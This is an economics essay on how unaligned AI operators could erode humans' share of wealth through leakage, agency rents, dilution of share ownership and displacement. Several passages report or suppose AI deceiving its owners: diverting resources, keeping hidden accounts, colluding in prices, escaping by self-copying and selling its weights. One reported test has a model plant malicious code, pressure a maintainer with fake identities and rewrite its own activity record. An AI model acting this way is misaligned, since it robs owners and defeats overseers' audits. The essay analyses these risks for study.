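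The share equation gives the point at which hiring the unaligned AI stops costing humans share. Suppose it produces $\tau$ more per unit of capital than the aligned AI, and keeps and saves $k$ of that. Hiring it lowers the share at a rate of $k$, and using aligned AI lowers it at $(1-h)\tau$. The first rate is smaller only if

$$\frac{k}{\tau} < 1 - h.$$

Humans must therefore capture more than a fraction $h$ of the extra output. If their share is 99%, they need more than 99% of it, so the operator must save less than 0.01 of each extra unit produced per year. If their share is 50%, they need only more than half. People are most vulnerable to a bad bargain when they own nearly everything, which is also when losing a small part of the extra output seems least serious.

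Christiano worried about people giving their resources to some unaligned AI, and contrasted this with "simply opting out of competition". Suppose humans opted out by leaving all their capital idle and earning nothing, while unaligned AI earned 11%. Humans would be down to half of all wealth in about 42 years. For roughly the first 34 years, they would hold a larger share than if they had invested at 11% and leaked 1% a year to unaligned AI, though they would be far poorer.

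Leakage also increases the effect of the other terms. With a spending gap of 4% and no leakage, the share takes 115 years to fall to half. Adding 0.1% leakage shortens this to about 83 years, because the unaligned fortune is larger from the beginning and the spending gap therefore has more effect. Even if humans started with 100% of wealth, the same gap and leakage would reduce their share to half in about 91 years, whereas without leakage the gap could never reduce it.

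### Millidge's dilution argument

Beren Millidge, who writes about AI on his own website, argues that people cannot keep control of an AI economy by owning its capital. He compares them with the landowning aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and much of the political power but lost its dominance within 100 to 200 years. He also argues mathematically that it is essentially impossible for existing owners to keep ownership of a dynamic economy unless they capture 100% of the value. If newcomers get 1% of the value in one round, they hold 1% of the capital in the next, and the owners' share keeps falling geometrically. A reader commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay cited Millidge in predicting that the human share of capital will fall to roughly zero.

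The arithmetic is right if newcomers save what leaks from the owners. After $n$ rounds the owners hold $0.99^n$ of the total, which falls to half after about 69 rounds. This is the leakage case of the share equation, with each round lasting one year.

Millidge does not say how long a round lasts, though, and the result depends heavily on what the 1% is a percentage of. In the table, humans leak 1% of their wealth every year. If newcomers instead take 1% of the new value that the owners' capital produces, and everyone reinvests everything, then the owners' share after $n$ doublings of total wealth is $2^{-0.01n}$. This kind of leak poses little threat to owners, because their share takes 100 doublings to fall to half, by which time the economy would be about $10^{30}$ times its original size.

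His practical conclusion, that a few generations dilute the original owners almost entirely, depends on a much bigger leak. He thinks existing owners today probably get less than 50% of the value, but gives no data for this. With a leak of half, the owners' share falls to 50% after two doublings and to about 3% after ten, so dilution is fast. His claim that faster growth speeds up the replacement of old owners also holds for a leak from new value, but not for a fixed yearly fee on wealth, because $r$ then cancels.

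Even a leak of half lowers the human share only if the newcomers are unaligned AI. When an industrialist overtook a duke, the duke's share fell but the human share stayed at 100%. Historical turnover among human fortunes therefore shows how quickly newcomers can rise, but not how much wealth would leave human hands, since that depends on who owns the newcomers.

The argument also fails for any wealth that newcomers consume. Suppose unaligned operators take 1% of human wealth a year and save a quarter of it. Leakage is then 0.25%, and the other 0.75% counts toward the return gap. Starting from 99%, the human share takes about 157 years to fall to half, compared with 68 if the operators saved everything they took. If they consumed all of it, the fall would take 460 years, and humans who started with all the wealth would never lose any share.

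Newcomers might also spend their accumulated wealth faster. If leakage $\varphi$ is 1% a year and unaligned AI spends four percentage points more of its wealth each year than humans do, $s$ is −4%. The human share $h$ then stops falling at 75%, where $\varphi = 0.04(1-h)$. So a share can survive a permanent leak, contrary to Millidge's claim that this is nearly impossible.

Counting on this would be unwise. Some unaligned AIs will be thriftier than others and will come to own most of the unaligned wealth, so the average $c_U$ should fall over time. Newly rich people have usually had children who spent the money, but an AI with a long-range goal may have no use for consumption except as a means to that goal, and building more computers for itself would count as saving.

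### Falling share and falling wealth

Human wealth grows at $r - \varphi - \delta - c_H$ a year, so it keeps rising as long as $r$ is larger than the other three together. The return $r$ does not affect the share in the equation, but it largely determines whether people get richer. In the leakage case, humans lose nearly two-thirds of their share in a century while becoming 22,000 times as wealthy. If $r$ were only 3% and both sides spent 4% of their wealth a year, the human share would stay at 99% and everybody would get poorer.

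In Pinter's model, wealth can fall while the human share stays at 100% throughout, because people own every firm and the AI agents own nothing. The more capacity the agents divert, the more likely a common loss that destroys part of the economy's output. That prospect makes useful work less attractive to the agents, who then divert more. The economy can settle in a state with little diversion or in one with a lot, and in the high-diversion state both profits and human consumption are low. When Pinter lets households save over many periods, a common loss shrinks the stock of AI capacity, and saving gradually rebuilds it.

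Millidge accepts that a falling share need not hurt living standards. He thinks nearly everyone could plausibly live in extraordinary abundance while their share of the economy shrinks towards zero, and he notes that a minor rich person today probably lives better than a powerful lord did several centuries ago. Christiano takes a similar view of agency rents, the extra income agents get because the people who hire them cannot monitor them perfectly. In an exchange reported in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, he says such rents enrich AI systems collectively, but humans are still better off in absolute terms unless a conflict follows. He compares this to China's rise, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms.

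The conflict he has in mind includes a race for scarce resources, and a peaceful market can produce a mild form of that race. Suppose there are 1,000 sites with good access to energy, nobody can make more, and humans and unaligned AI spend the same fraction of their wealth on them. Humans with 99% of all wealth get 990 sites. After a century of 1% leakage they get about 360, although they are 22,000 times as rich. Greater wealth buys more of whatever machines can reproduce, but a buyer's share of anything in fixed supply depends on relative wealth. A falling share of wealth therefore leaves living standards intact only if people can meet their needs with a shrinking fraction of the world's land and energy.

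*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* describes a dual economy that could turn from peaceful to violent. Inequality among people may even decline while their combined share of wealth vanishes. But the two economies may come into conflict over limited energy, land or minerals, and a sufficiently capable AI could then ignore human property rights altogether. It would decide how much income people received, possibly none.

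Short of that, a falling share matters most to people who care about their place in the future distribution rather than the size of their future budget. Trammell and Patel write their advice on saving and investing for these people. Someone who cares only about their budget could accept a leak of 1% a year if $r$ were high and property were safe.

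## What the operators of capital keep

Operators that compete for human-owned capital may still keep part of the income it earns. The leakage rate $\varphi$ is the part that unaligned operators keep and save. An operator can keep income if it has a skill that its rivals lack, or if the owner can't see what it knows and does. Economists have studied scarce skill closely in fund managers, who earn a great deal although their clients on average do no better than the market.

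### Skilled managers and ordinary returns

Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, model managers who differ in their ability to beat a passive benchmark, an investment of equal risk that anyone can buy. Managers and investors have the same information. Neither knows a manager's ability at the start, and both learn about it from the fund's returns. A bigger fund costs more to run per dollar, because the manager's research has to cover more money and larger trades move prices against the fund.

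Let $a$ be the return above the benchmark that investors expect from the manager before costs, $q$ the size of the fund, $C(q)$ the cost of running it, and $f$ the fee as a fraction of the fund. Investors add money as long as they expect to beat the benchmark and withdraw it when they expect to fall short, so the fund settles at the size where

$$a = \frac{C(q)}{q} + f, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad fq = aq - C(q).$$

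The left side of the second equation is the manager's income, and the right side is everything the manager adds to the benchmark after costs, so the manager keeps all of that added value.

Suppose investors expect a manager to beat the benchmark by 4 percentage points before costs, and the fund's running costs are 1% of its value for every \$100 million in it. If the manager charges a 1% fee, money flows in until the fund reaches \$300 million. Running costs then use up 3 of the 4 points and the fee uses up the other, so investors earn the market return and the manager earns \$3 million a year.

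The manager adds the most value when the fund holds \$200 million, where 2% of the fund, or \$4 million, remains after costs. The manager could collect all of it by charging a 2% fee. The manager could also leave the fee at 1%, let the fund grow to \$400 million, and put half of the money in the benchmark, which would also bring in \$4 million. Investors earn the market return in both cases, and the percentage fee is a poor guide to how much the manager earns.

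If the manager has a good year and investors raise their estimate from 4 points to 5, they invest more until that advantage is gone too. So in the model, good performance need not last even though skill does. It also means an owner who checks only whether a fund matches the market can't tell how much its operator is keeping.

In an earlier version of the paper, Berk and Green (2002) fitted the model to data on the flow of money into funds and on fund survival. The data were consistent with 80% of active managers having at least enough skill to earn back their fees. That estimate depends on the model, and Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that the model wrongly accounts for changes in fund size caused by investment returns. This criticism probably weakens the 80% estimate more than it weakens the basic argument that investors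 who compete to hire a skilled manager bid away their own gain.

Passive owners can receive the full market return and still see their share of wealth fall. Suppose human capital and unaligned AI's capital both earn $r$, and AI operators also earn and save a rent equal to 1% of human wealth a year. When humans hold 99% of wealth, their share falls by 0.99% a year, compared with 1% if the owners had paid the rent out of their own return.

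Berk and Green also assume that managers' actions do not affect the benchmark. This is reasonable for one fund in a large market, but not for AI that operates most of the world's capital, because the market return would then be whatever the operators pay out.

### Who collects when people can copy the skill

Talented fund managers are scarce partly because each can cover only so many markets at once. AI removes this limit, since a developer can run one copy for every market. But copying doesn't remove the other cost in Berk and Green's model, which is that buying raises prices. A hundred copies that buy the same undervalued company raise its price just as equally good advisers would, so good opportunities can remain scarce even if intelligence becomes cheap.

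How cheap AI becomes depends on how many firms supply it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) gives evidence that suppliers can lose pricing power quickly. DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in mid-2026, both open-weight models that anyone can download and run, came close to the best proprietary Western models at a fraction of the cost. Each led investors to cut the prices of AI-related assets sharply. Brunnermeier also warns that if one or a few firms capture the technology's value, they can extract undue rents from the rest of the economy, and he recommends rules that keep the cost of switching between suppliers low.

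If people own a skilled AI, they collect the rent on its skill, so the human share doesn't change. Robin Hanson, an economist who has argued with Christiano about this, compares such AIs to slaves, whose owners took most of their wages above subsistence. Christiano agrees that an AI doesn't become rich just by being extremely capable, but only by keeping earnings its owners fail to collect.

The AI must also be able to store what it keeps. It could hold money in an account, buy hardware and run more copies of itself, or build influence over people. All of these are harder for a program that its owner switches off after each task. So even a dishonest AI with nowhere to save produces little leakage, although the owner may still lose output.

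### Agency rents

Economists call the person who pays an agent the principal, so here owners are principals and operators are their agents. According to Hanson's *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, agency rents arise when neither the principal nor other possible agents can see everything the agent knows and does.

An example shows why an owner might knowingly pay such a rent. Suppose the plant, with the usual 100 of capital, brings in 12 in a good year and 2 in a bad one. If the operator is careful, nine years in ten are good, so the average is 11. If the operator uses some of the plant's computers for its own projects, which are worth 0.3 a year to it, only six years in ten are good and the average falls to 8. The owner can see whether the year was good but not why.

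The owner can't fine an operator that has no money, and so pays it a bonus $w$ in good years and nothing in bad ones. The operator will be careful only if

$$0.9\,w \;\geq\; 0.6\,w + 0.3, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w \geq 1.$$

The smallest bonus that works is 1, which costs the owner 0.9 a year on average. The operator gives up only 0.3 by being careful, so it receives three times what it gives up. The owner keeps 10.1, slightly more than the 10 that an aligned operator would deliver.

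Competition helps the owner less here than it does when the operator has a scarce skill. Another unaligned AI might offer to do the job for a bonus of 0.5, but the owner should refuse, because for that bonus the newcomer would do better by diverting the computers, leaving the owner with 7.7. The owner can instead look for an operator that has less to gain from diversion, or monitor better. Suppose an audit exposes half of the good years in which the operator was careless, and the owner withholds the bonus in those years. A bonus of 0.5 is then enough, the average rent halves to 0.45, and the owner keeps 10.55.

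A deposit would remove the rent. If the operator put up 0.9, forfeited it after a bad year and received 0.1 after a good one, it would have just enough reason to be careful and would earn nothing on average. Only an operator with savings can post a deposit. Agency rents may therefore be largest when AIs own little, which is also when leakage reduces the human share fastest compared with the other terms.

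The option of hiring an aligned AI limits what the owner will pay. If the operator's private projects were worth 0.4 to it, the necessary bonus would average 1.2 a year. That would leave the owner with 9.8, and the owner would do better to hire the aligned AI. Human owners as a group would lose share even if they paid 0.9, because they would capture only a tenth of the extra output.

### Whether smarter agents cost more

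Christiano worried that machine learning would widen the gap between easily measured goals, such as reported profit, and what people want. He also worried that AI systems would gradually gain influence of their own. Hanson read these worries as a prediction that agency problems would become vastly worse as AI improved, and replied that he knew of nothing in the large academic literature on agency to support it.

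He starts from the idea that if an economy does twice as much and gets twice as much value from it, agents' rents and the losses from poor agency plausibly also roughly double. The literature has found that agency is harder when, among other things, more of what agents know and do is hidden, outcomes are noisier, agents are more unusual, and agents can coordinate more easily. It has not found that smarter agents are worse, all else equal. Its models typically assume perfectly rational agents, which he describes as infinitely smart, and still produce modest rents.

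Hanson illustrates this with a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs people to manage a kingdom. He suspects that the child does better by picking a more capable adviser, and also when the whole pool of advisers improves. Christiano replied in the comments that the child does worse when the king next door gets much smarter advisers, because keeping up then forces the child to defer to advisers on matters too complex for a child to follow. An owner under an alignment tax is in the same situation, and can refuse an operator that is hard to supervise only by accepting a lower return than others get.

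Christiano also objected that the standard models make both the principal and the agent infinitely smart. He would treat an agent's greater intelligence much like extra private information, which does raise rents. Hanson answered that some models pair a limited principal with a fully rational agent and don't show huge added rents. However, the literature review that reported Christiano's comparison with China found only two papers in which the principal's reasoning was more limited than the agent's, despite an extensive search and conversations with several contract theorists.

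The review's other findings suggest that AI could either raise or lower rents. More complex and opaque tasks leave larger rents because they are harder to monitor, so rents should grow if AI takes on work that people can't follow. But more candidates for a job should reduce rents, and copying an AI is much easier than training another person, though this doesn't help if the copies share a goal and won't compete. The review concluded that the results depend too much on each model's assumptions to give a general answer about the size of AI's agency rents.

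Hanson's proportionality would let people grow richer with the economy, but it wouldn't protect their share of wealth. If agents kept and saved 9% of the income from human-owned capital, as the operator above nearly does, humans would be down to about half of all wealth after 11 doublings of the economy, even if agency problems never got worse. Humans could therefore lose influence, as Christiano worries, with only ordinary rents and enough growth.

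There is little experimental evidence on AI agency rents. A comment under Hanson's post describes a study by Phelps and Ranson (2023), who gave agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task. Both sometimes overrode their principal's objectives. The study is evidence that an AI's conduct can conflict with its principal's aims, but the models are old, the task was small, and neither model kept any money, so it does not show how much an AI could save.

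### Surplus that owners cannot price

Millidge's third argument against passive ownership is that owners don't know enough about their customers to keep all the value their capital creates. To keep it all, he argues, they would need a monopoly, for example on capital itself, and would have to charge each user the most that user would pay. If they charge an independent AI less than that, it can save the difference and invest it.

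Millidge contrasts two kinds of tenant. A feudal landlord knew roughly what a field yielded and could set the rent to take nearly everything above the farmer's subsistence. When an industrialist wanted the same land for a factory, the landlord did not know what it was worth for that purpose, so the industrialist kept much of the gain. Millidge expects AI to resemble the factory case, because new technology makes value hard to predict.

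Suppose three AI operators each want one machine and could earn 10, 12 and 16 a year from it, respectively. A monopoly owner who must set a single price does best by charging 10, which brings in 30. A price of 12 would attract only two operators and bring in 24. The machines produce 38 in total, so even under a monopoly the operators keep 8, or about a fifth.

Competition would remove this surplus once other AIs learned to use the machines equally well, so Millidge's argument is strongest for discoveries that rivals can't quickly copy. A fast-growing economy could keep producing new discoveries. The argument also works only if AIs own themselves or can at least hide what they earn.

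Owners can also ask for a share of the output instead of setting a price. If they took 90% of whatever each machine produced, they would collect 34.2 without knowing which operator was the best. Carroll (2015), whose result Brunnermeier describes, shows that a simple contract of this type is optimal for a principal who is unsure what actions the agent could take and wants protection against the worst case. The operator, however, keeps its fixed percentage for as long as the contract lasts. The owner must also be able to measure the output, and an operator could prevent this by keeping two sets of accounts.

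### Operators that understand their owners

Brunnermeier argues that AI may make hidden conduct a deeper problem than it is in the usual models. In those models, principal and agent know different facts but think in the same terms, so an auditor who obtained the facts could interpret them. He uses "asymmetric understanding" to describe a situation where one party can reliably predict how the other will respond, while the second party's best available picture of the first is systematically wrong. AI learns about people from an enormous amount of human writing, but people have no comparable way to learn how the AI decides.

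His example is a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Professional commentators first thought it was a mistake, but it later helped the program win. The asymmetry disappeared once commentators had worked out the move's logic, so it can last only if the AI's decisions remain unexplainable in practice and the AI adapts when people try to predict it from its past results.

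Brunnermeier lists four ways in which delegating to such an AI differs from hiring a person:

- The AI's decision rule is hidden, whereas a person usually hides effort or private facts.
- The conflict comes from an objective that people specified incompletely, rather than from a wish to shirk.
- Audits help less, because the auditor can't interpret what they turn up.
- The AI's own explanations are unreliable, since the same opaque process produces them, and it may even be opaque on purpose.

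In the agency example, the owner knew that diverting the computers was worth 0.3 to the operator. Suppose it is actually worth 0.4, and the owner, unable to understand the AI's aims, still pays a bonus of 1. The operator now prefers to divert. It gets 1 a year from the bonus and its projects combined, while the owner gets 7.4 instead of the expected 10.1. The remaining 2.6 of the 11 is lost output, which belongs in the return gap. The limit set by the aligned alternative no longer protects this owner, because the owner doesn't know that the aligned operator would have been better.

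Good returns may not be enough reason for an owner to trust an investment that nobody understands. Brunnermeier discusses aspirin, which doctors prescribed for seven decades before anyone explained how it worked. That was safe because aspirin's effects are stable and it doesn't adapt to the people testing it. But an AI told to maximise returns while keeping a measure of risk low might find trades that score well on the measure and occasionally lose very large sums. Its owner would see excellent results for years, and the operator might collect a bonus in each of those years.

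Recent safety tests show that an AI can interfere with monitoring. Brunnermeier reports that in August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into an open-source project, invented identities to pressure its maintainer, and edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused. The testers had switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. But an operator that can rewrite the record of its own work could defeat the kind of audit that halved the rent in the example.

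Asymmetric understanding could also weaken competition among operators. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), cited in the same paper, find that AI traders can manipulate prices together in ways nobody can detect, and Brunnermeier notes that they can do this without communicating or intending to. Anand and colleagues (2025) find that programs that learn by trial and error coordinate more than large language models, whose behaviour varies and is hard to predict. Owners therefore have a reason to prefer operators built in different ways. Rules could help by making firms liable for the outcome, since there may be no message or motive for a court to find.

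Requiring a person to approve large transactions is a weaker safeguard. If the threshold is too high, the AI makes important transactions alone, and if it is too low, people approve everything without reading it. If nobody can explain a transaction, even a careful approver can only guess whether to approve it.

Brunnermeier presents all of this as a speculative adverse scenario and thinks AI's advantages for finance likely outweigh the risks. He doesn't estimate any rents. His paper gives a reason to distrust forecasts of $\varphi$ that rest on human agents, but it doesn't show how far off they are.

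### An AI that leaves with its own skill

Xu and Shulman (2021), in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, consider an AI that escapes instead of working for somebody else. In their example, a company called Alpha spends \$1 trillion training an AI called Alice, which copies itself onto the internet. Alpha seems to have between a hundred and a million times Alice's resources, so Alice would need to grow much faster than Alpha to catch up.

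Xu and Shulman think this comparison leaves out Alice's main asset. They imagine an employee with \$100 million who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund. The employee's money equals only 0.01% of the fund, but if the employee knows the fund's trading strategies, that knowledge could be worth closer to 10%. Similarly, Alice is the trained model that Alpha paid for, and can sell it to a competitor, Beta.

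The paper bases its estimate of the sale price on what the model cost to train. If investors see powerful AI coming, they bid up the price of chips and researchers until training a model returns perhaps three times its cost, but not thirty times. A monopoly on Alice's skills would then be worth \$1 trillion to \$3 trillion. The paper assumes that competition between Alpha and Beta halves the profits and that Beta gets 10% to 50% of the market, and concludes that the model is worth \$50 billion to \$1.5 trillion to Beta. Multiplying these assumptions gives an upper figure of only \$750 billion. The training cost is a rough guide to Alice's value, not a strict limit, and the paper notes that the price could exceed the cost if chips had become more expensive since training.

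In the share equation, such a sale is a single transfer. If Beta paid Alice 1% of the world's wealth, the human share would drop immediately from 99% to 98% and stay there, as long as nothing else leaked and the other terms were zero. Alpha's lost profits go mostly to its customers through lower prices, so they remain in human hands.

The commenters disagreed about the size of the threat. Ben Pace pointed out that two sellers can cut profits by far more than half, because each can undercut the other until the price reaches the cost of production. Xu replied that the marginal cost of software is very low, and that he wasn't sure how this works out in practice. If Pace is right, Beta would pay Alice much less. Its offer should fall further because Alice might sell the same model to a third company the following week.

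Hoagy, another commenter, questioned the arithmetic of the hedge fund story. Xu and Shulman say that an employee who started with a ten-thousandth of the fund's money and grew it at twice the fund's yearly rate would catch up in 13 years. That is true only if the employee's fortune doubles relative to the fund's every year. If the fund earns 5% and the employee 10%, catching up takes 189 years by Hoagy's estimate and about 198 with exact compounding. Xu and Shulman's main point still holds after this correction, because it depends on the value of the stolen knowledge rather than on growth. Hoagy thought that attracting other people's capital could take much less time than either figure, and he gave the large passive funds as an example of managers who gathered trillions with only small advantages in price.

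Donald Hobson and Daniel Kokotajlo rejected resources as the measure altogether, since a clever AI might sabotage a richer opponent or take its property. No value of $\varphi$ captures the possibility that nobody will honour ownership.

### Turning fees into a leakage rate

Existing charges for managing capital suggest how large $\varphi$ might be. The table applies four such charges to 100 of capital that yields 11 a year. They illustrate scale and are not industry averages.

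| Illustrative charge | Taken from 100 of capital each year | As a fraction of the income |
|---|---|---|
| Index fund charging 0.1% of assets | 0.1 | 1% |
| Chief executive paid \$20 million to run a company worth \$20 billion | 0.1 | 1% |
| Actively managed fund charging 1% of assets | 1.0 | 9% |
| Private equity manager charging 2% of assets and a fifth of the remaining profit | 3.8 | 35% |

If an unaligned operator saved the whole charge, the human share would fall to half in about 18 years at the private equity rate and about 680 years at the index fund rate. But leakage is smaller than the charge, because the operator has to pay for computing out of the charge. If the private equity manager's 2% just covered its costs, leakage would be 1.8% a year.

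Charges also add up along a chain. A saver might pay a pension provider, which pays a fund, which owns a company that pays its management. If three unaligned operators in this chain each saved 0.5% of the capital, total leakage would be 1.5%, even if each looked cheap.

Hidden takings need a separate estimate. The chief executive in the table costs shareholders 0.1% a year in pay, but could cost them another 1% a year by having the company pay \$400 million for supplies worth \$200 million from a firm the executive secretly controls. A low published fee is therefore weak evidence that an operator takes little when the operator also decides whom the company pays.

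Today people receive nearly all the fees for operating capital, so almost none of this money leaks to unaligned AI. If unaligned AI took over these jobs at the same fees and could save what it earned, leakage would begin even though owners' returns would not change.

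## New firms and new kinds of capital

Fees and hidden takings reduce what owners receive from existing capital. Even without these losses, owners would face another problem, because a growing economy keeps adding companies and sometimes new kinds of capital. Someone who owns 1% of everything today does not automatically own 1% of a company founded next year.

### What holding the whole market guarantees

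The usual case for index funds rests on a short piece of arithmetic. Sharpe (1991), in *The Arithmetic of Active Management*, begins by choosing a market, such as the S&P 500 index of large American companies. A passive investor holds that whole market as an index fund would, and so owns the same percentage of each company. Every other investor is active. If passive investors hold a fraction $p$ of the market, its return is

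$$R_M = p\,R_P + (1-p)\,R_A,$$

where $R_P$ is the average return of passive investors and $R_A$ that of active ones. Passive investors hold a small copy of the market, so before costs $R_P = R_M$. The equation then holds only if $R_A = R_M$ as well. The average active dollar therefore earns exactly the market return before costs. After costs it earns less than the average passive dollar, because active investors spend more on research and trading.

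Passive ownership gives people some protection against an AI that invests better than they do. Suppose passive people hold 50% of the market, active people hold 49% and an unaligned AI holds 1%. The market returns 11%, but the AI earns 31% by trading well. Its extra gain comes entirely from the active people, whose return falls to about 10.6%. Passive people still earn 11% because they don't trade against the AI.

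Sharpe's result covers a fixed set of shares over a single period. In his footnotes he sets aside new listings and assumes passive investors buy before the period begins and sell after it ends. He adds that when passive investors have to trade, active investors may gain from them.

### Buying into new companies

Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, bases his objection on what those footnotes leave out. People call investors passive if they hold shares in proportion to their market value, or if they never trade. The two definitions are equivalent while the set of shares stays fixed, because a price change affects a share's weight in the fund and in the market equally. They differ once companies issue new shares. Someone who bought the whole American stock market in 1926 and never traded again would have owned only about 60% of it ten years later. Keeping up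 with every change between 1926 and 2015 would have taken trades worth an average of 7.6% of the market's value a year, by Pedersen's broadest count, which includes mergers that may not require any trading.

Passive investors can lose to better-informed investors when they buy newly issued shares. Suppose two companies each offer 10 new shares at a price of 10. Once trading starts, the good company's shares turn out to be worth 12 and the bad company's 8. Passive investors own half the market, so they order 5 shares of each. Informed investors order 15 shares of the good company and none of the bad one. The good company has orders for 20 shares and fills half of each order, so passive investors get 2.5 good shares and 5 bad ones. They pay 75 for shares worth 70, even though the 20 shares on offer were fairly priced on average.

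Investors who stay out of new offerings avoid this loss but miss the discount on good ones. Pedersen reports that American companies have sold their first public shares at 10–20% below the price at which they then traded. New listings come to about 1.2% of the market's value a year, so an informed buyer gains roughly 0.18 percentage points a year on a passive investor. Later share issues add about 0.06 percentage points. An index also changes its membership, and the prices of added stocks rise before an index fund can buy them. Pedersen cites an estimate that this costs holders of the S&P 500 at least 0.21–0.28% a year.

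A company's earlier owners bear the discount on its new shares, so the effect on the human share depends on who those owners are and who buys. If unaligned AI made the whole 0.24 points a year at people's expense and saved it, the human share would take about 285 years to fall from 99% to 50%. This assumes that new companies appear at the historical rate. If new listings rose tenfold, to 12% of the market a year, and the discount stayed the same, the gain on listings alone would be 1.8 points a year, and the fall would take 38 years.

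Pedersen expects the cost of passive investing to grow if most investors become passive. In the extreme case, nobody examines new companies and everybody buys a slice of each at whatever price its founders ask. Founders of worthless companies would rush to sell, many of these companies would fail, and investors would leave the market, so even good companies could not raise money. So somebody has to examine new companies, and if aligned AI does it on behalf of people, people keep the gains that informed investors make. People as a group therefore have a reason not to be entirely passive.

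Pedersen is a principal at AQR, an investment firm that sells active management, so he has an interest in this conclusion. But he also calls the low-cost index fund one of the most investor-friendly inventions in finance, and says the gains he identifies may be smaller than the fees active managers charge. Investors still argue about it. The CFA Institute's *From Sharpe to Pedersen* (2025) compares his correction with Sharpe's arithmetic and supports the view that active management isn't a zero-sum game.

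The correction is larger for companies that have no listed shares. A passive investor cannot demand a share of every private deal on the same terms as everyone else, so Pedersen concludes that nobody can hold private markets passively. A successful company typically starts out private, then lists on an exchange, and later enters an index. If it was worth 1 when private investors bought in and 100 when the index added it, an index fund misses that growth and earns the market return only from 100 onwards.

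### Dilution

An owner can also fall behind the economy when companies sell new shares at fair prices. Total profits can keep pace with the economy while profits per share lag, because new shares divide the total into more pieces. Bernstein and Arnott (2003), in *Earnings Growth*, found that American corporate profits had remained at about 8–10% of national output since 1929, apart from the Great Depression, so total profits grew about as fast as the economy. But from 1871, share prices rose by 2.48% a year after inflation, while output grew by 3.45%. Nearly one percentage point of that price growth came from investors paying more for each dollar of earnings, so earnings and dividends per share grew about 2 percentage points a year more slowly than the economy.

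Bernstein and Arnott checked this by counting shares. If the total value of the market rises tenfold while the average share price rises fivefold, the number of shares must have doubled. In general,

$$\text{net dilution} = \frac{1+c}{1+r_p} - 1,$$

where $c$ is the growth in the market's total value and $r_p$ the growth in share prices. Between the end of 1925 and the end of 2001, the American market's value grew 5.49 times as much as its prices, which works out at 2.3% a year. The count probably overstates how much capital was new, since an old private company that lists its shares for the first time also adds to it.

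Across 16 countries in the twentieth century, dividends per share grew on average 3.3 percentage points a year more slowly than output. The gap was 2.3 points in the seven countries that escaped heavy destruction and 4.1 in the nine that suffered it, where the owners of old shares had little claim on what people rebuilt. Japan had the widest gap, at 7.5 points, and Sweden the narrowest, at 0.2. Bernstein and Arnott suggest that rapid technological change could widen a peaceful country's gap towards that of the war-torn group, because obsolescence destroys the value of old plant "as surely as bombs and bullets". They did not test this, but it is the part of their argument most relevant to an economy that AI is transforming.

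Dilution is not in itself a loss when people pay for the new shares. If the market is worth 100, pays 5 in dividends and sells 5 of new shares, an owner with 10% receives 0.5, spends it on new shares and still has 10%. An owner who consumes the 0.5 ends up with 10 out of 105, or 9.5%. Pedersen puts American dividends at an average of 4.2% of the market's value a year. Investors could have kept their percentage of the market by reinvesting a little over half of that, given Bernstein and Arnott's rate of net new shares. Existing shareholders could therefore participate in the growth that came from new shares, and Bernstein and Arnott's statement that they could not is true only of money already invested in old shares.

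Most of this dilution works like a spending gap, reducing the share of the market held by people who live off their dividends while others save. But unlike the growth of a company that reinvests its own profits, it also affects owners who forget to buy new stock. At 2.3% a year, someone who never bought new stock would have kept about 80% of their original share of the market after ten years. The drop to 60% after 1926 was faster, and Bernstein and Arnott describe a rush of new listings between 1926 and 1930.

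Reinvestment doesn't help a passive owner when someone else receives new shares for less than their full value. Companies give shares to their managers, and founders keep large stakes in companies that cost them little to start. A passive owner can buy such a stake later at its market price, but by then the founder has already made the gain.

### When new companies destroy old ones

New companies may also reduce the value of what owners already hold. Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas (2012), in *Displacement risk and asset returns*, study this with an overlapping-generations model, in which new people enter the economy while older ones are still alive. In their model, innovation increases competition, which lowers existing firms' profits and makes older workers' skills less valuable. The gains go disproportionately to newcomers. Older people would like to insure themselves by owning part of what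 newcomers will create, but they can't contract with people who haven't yet entered the economy.

Investors usually reduce risk by holding shares in many companies, so that one firm's gains offset another's losses. Displacement harms existing firms together, so a fund that owns all of them still bears the risk. Investors want a higher return for bearing it, and Gârleanu and colleagues argue that this helps explain why shares have earned so much more than safe assets. They argue that it also helps explain the value premium, the tendency of shares that are cheap relative to the company's assets to earn more than expensive ones. Shares in firms well placed to profit from innovation protect their owners against displacement, so investors accept a lower average return on them.

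To judge how large the risk is, they estimated differences in consumption between generations of households. If innovation favours newcomers, total consumption can rise while existing households lose ground relative to them. One of the three explained in HuffPost that the usual economy-wide totals are therefore misleading, and that researchers should follow the same group of households over time. The estimates supported the model, but they describe shifts between human generations, and nobody has comparable data for an economy in which some of the newcomers are AIs.

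In a related model by Kogan and co-authors, the technology comes as new capital, which benefits workers but displaces existing firms and their shareholders. For most households today, higher wages would soften the loss on their shares, but people who no longer earn wages would not have that help. The model also implies that assets which do well in times of rapid innovation earn less on average, because investors value the protection. A cautious owner could therefore hold more of these assets than an index does and accept a permanently lower average return than the index's.

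The table shows how displacement by an unaligned AI could affect the human share. People start out owning all capital, worth 100. The AI then founds a company at almost no cost, and total wealth rises to 110.

| | Human wealth afterwards | Human share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| New company worth 10, harms no existing firm, AI keeps all of it | 100 | 91% |
| New company worth 30, destroys 20 of existing value, AI keeps all of it | 80 | 73% |
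| Same company, but people own 60% of it from the start | 98 | 89% |
| Same company, but people own all of it from the start | 110 | 100% |

People can prevent the fall to 73% only by holding the stake in the new company before its value becomes clear. Owning every existing company isn't enough, and buying the new shares once everyone knows they are worth 30 only exchanges 30 of old wealth for 30 of new. The table also shows that the human share depends only on the size of the AI's stake relative to total wealth, here 30 out of 110. Whether the company created its value or took it from existing firms affects how rich people are, but not their share.

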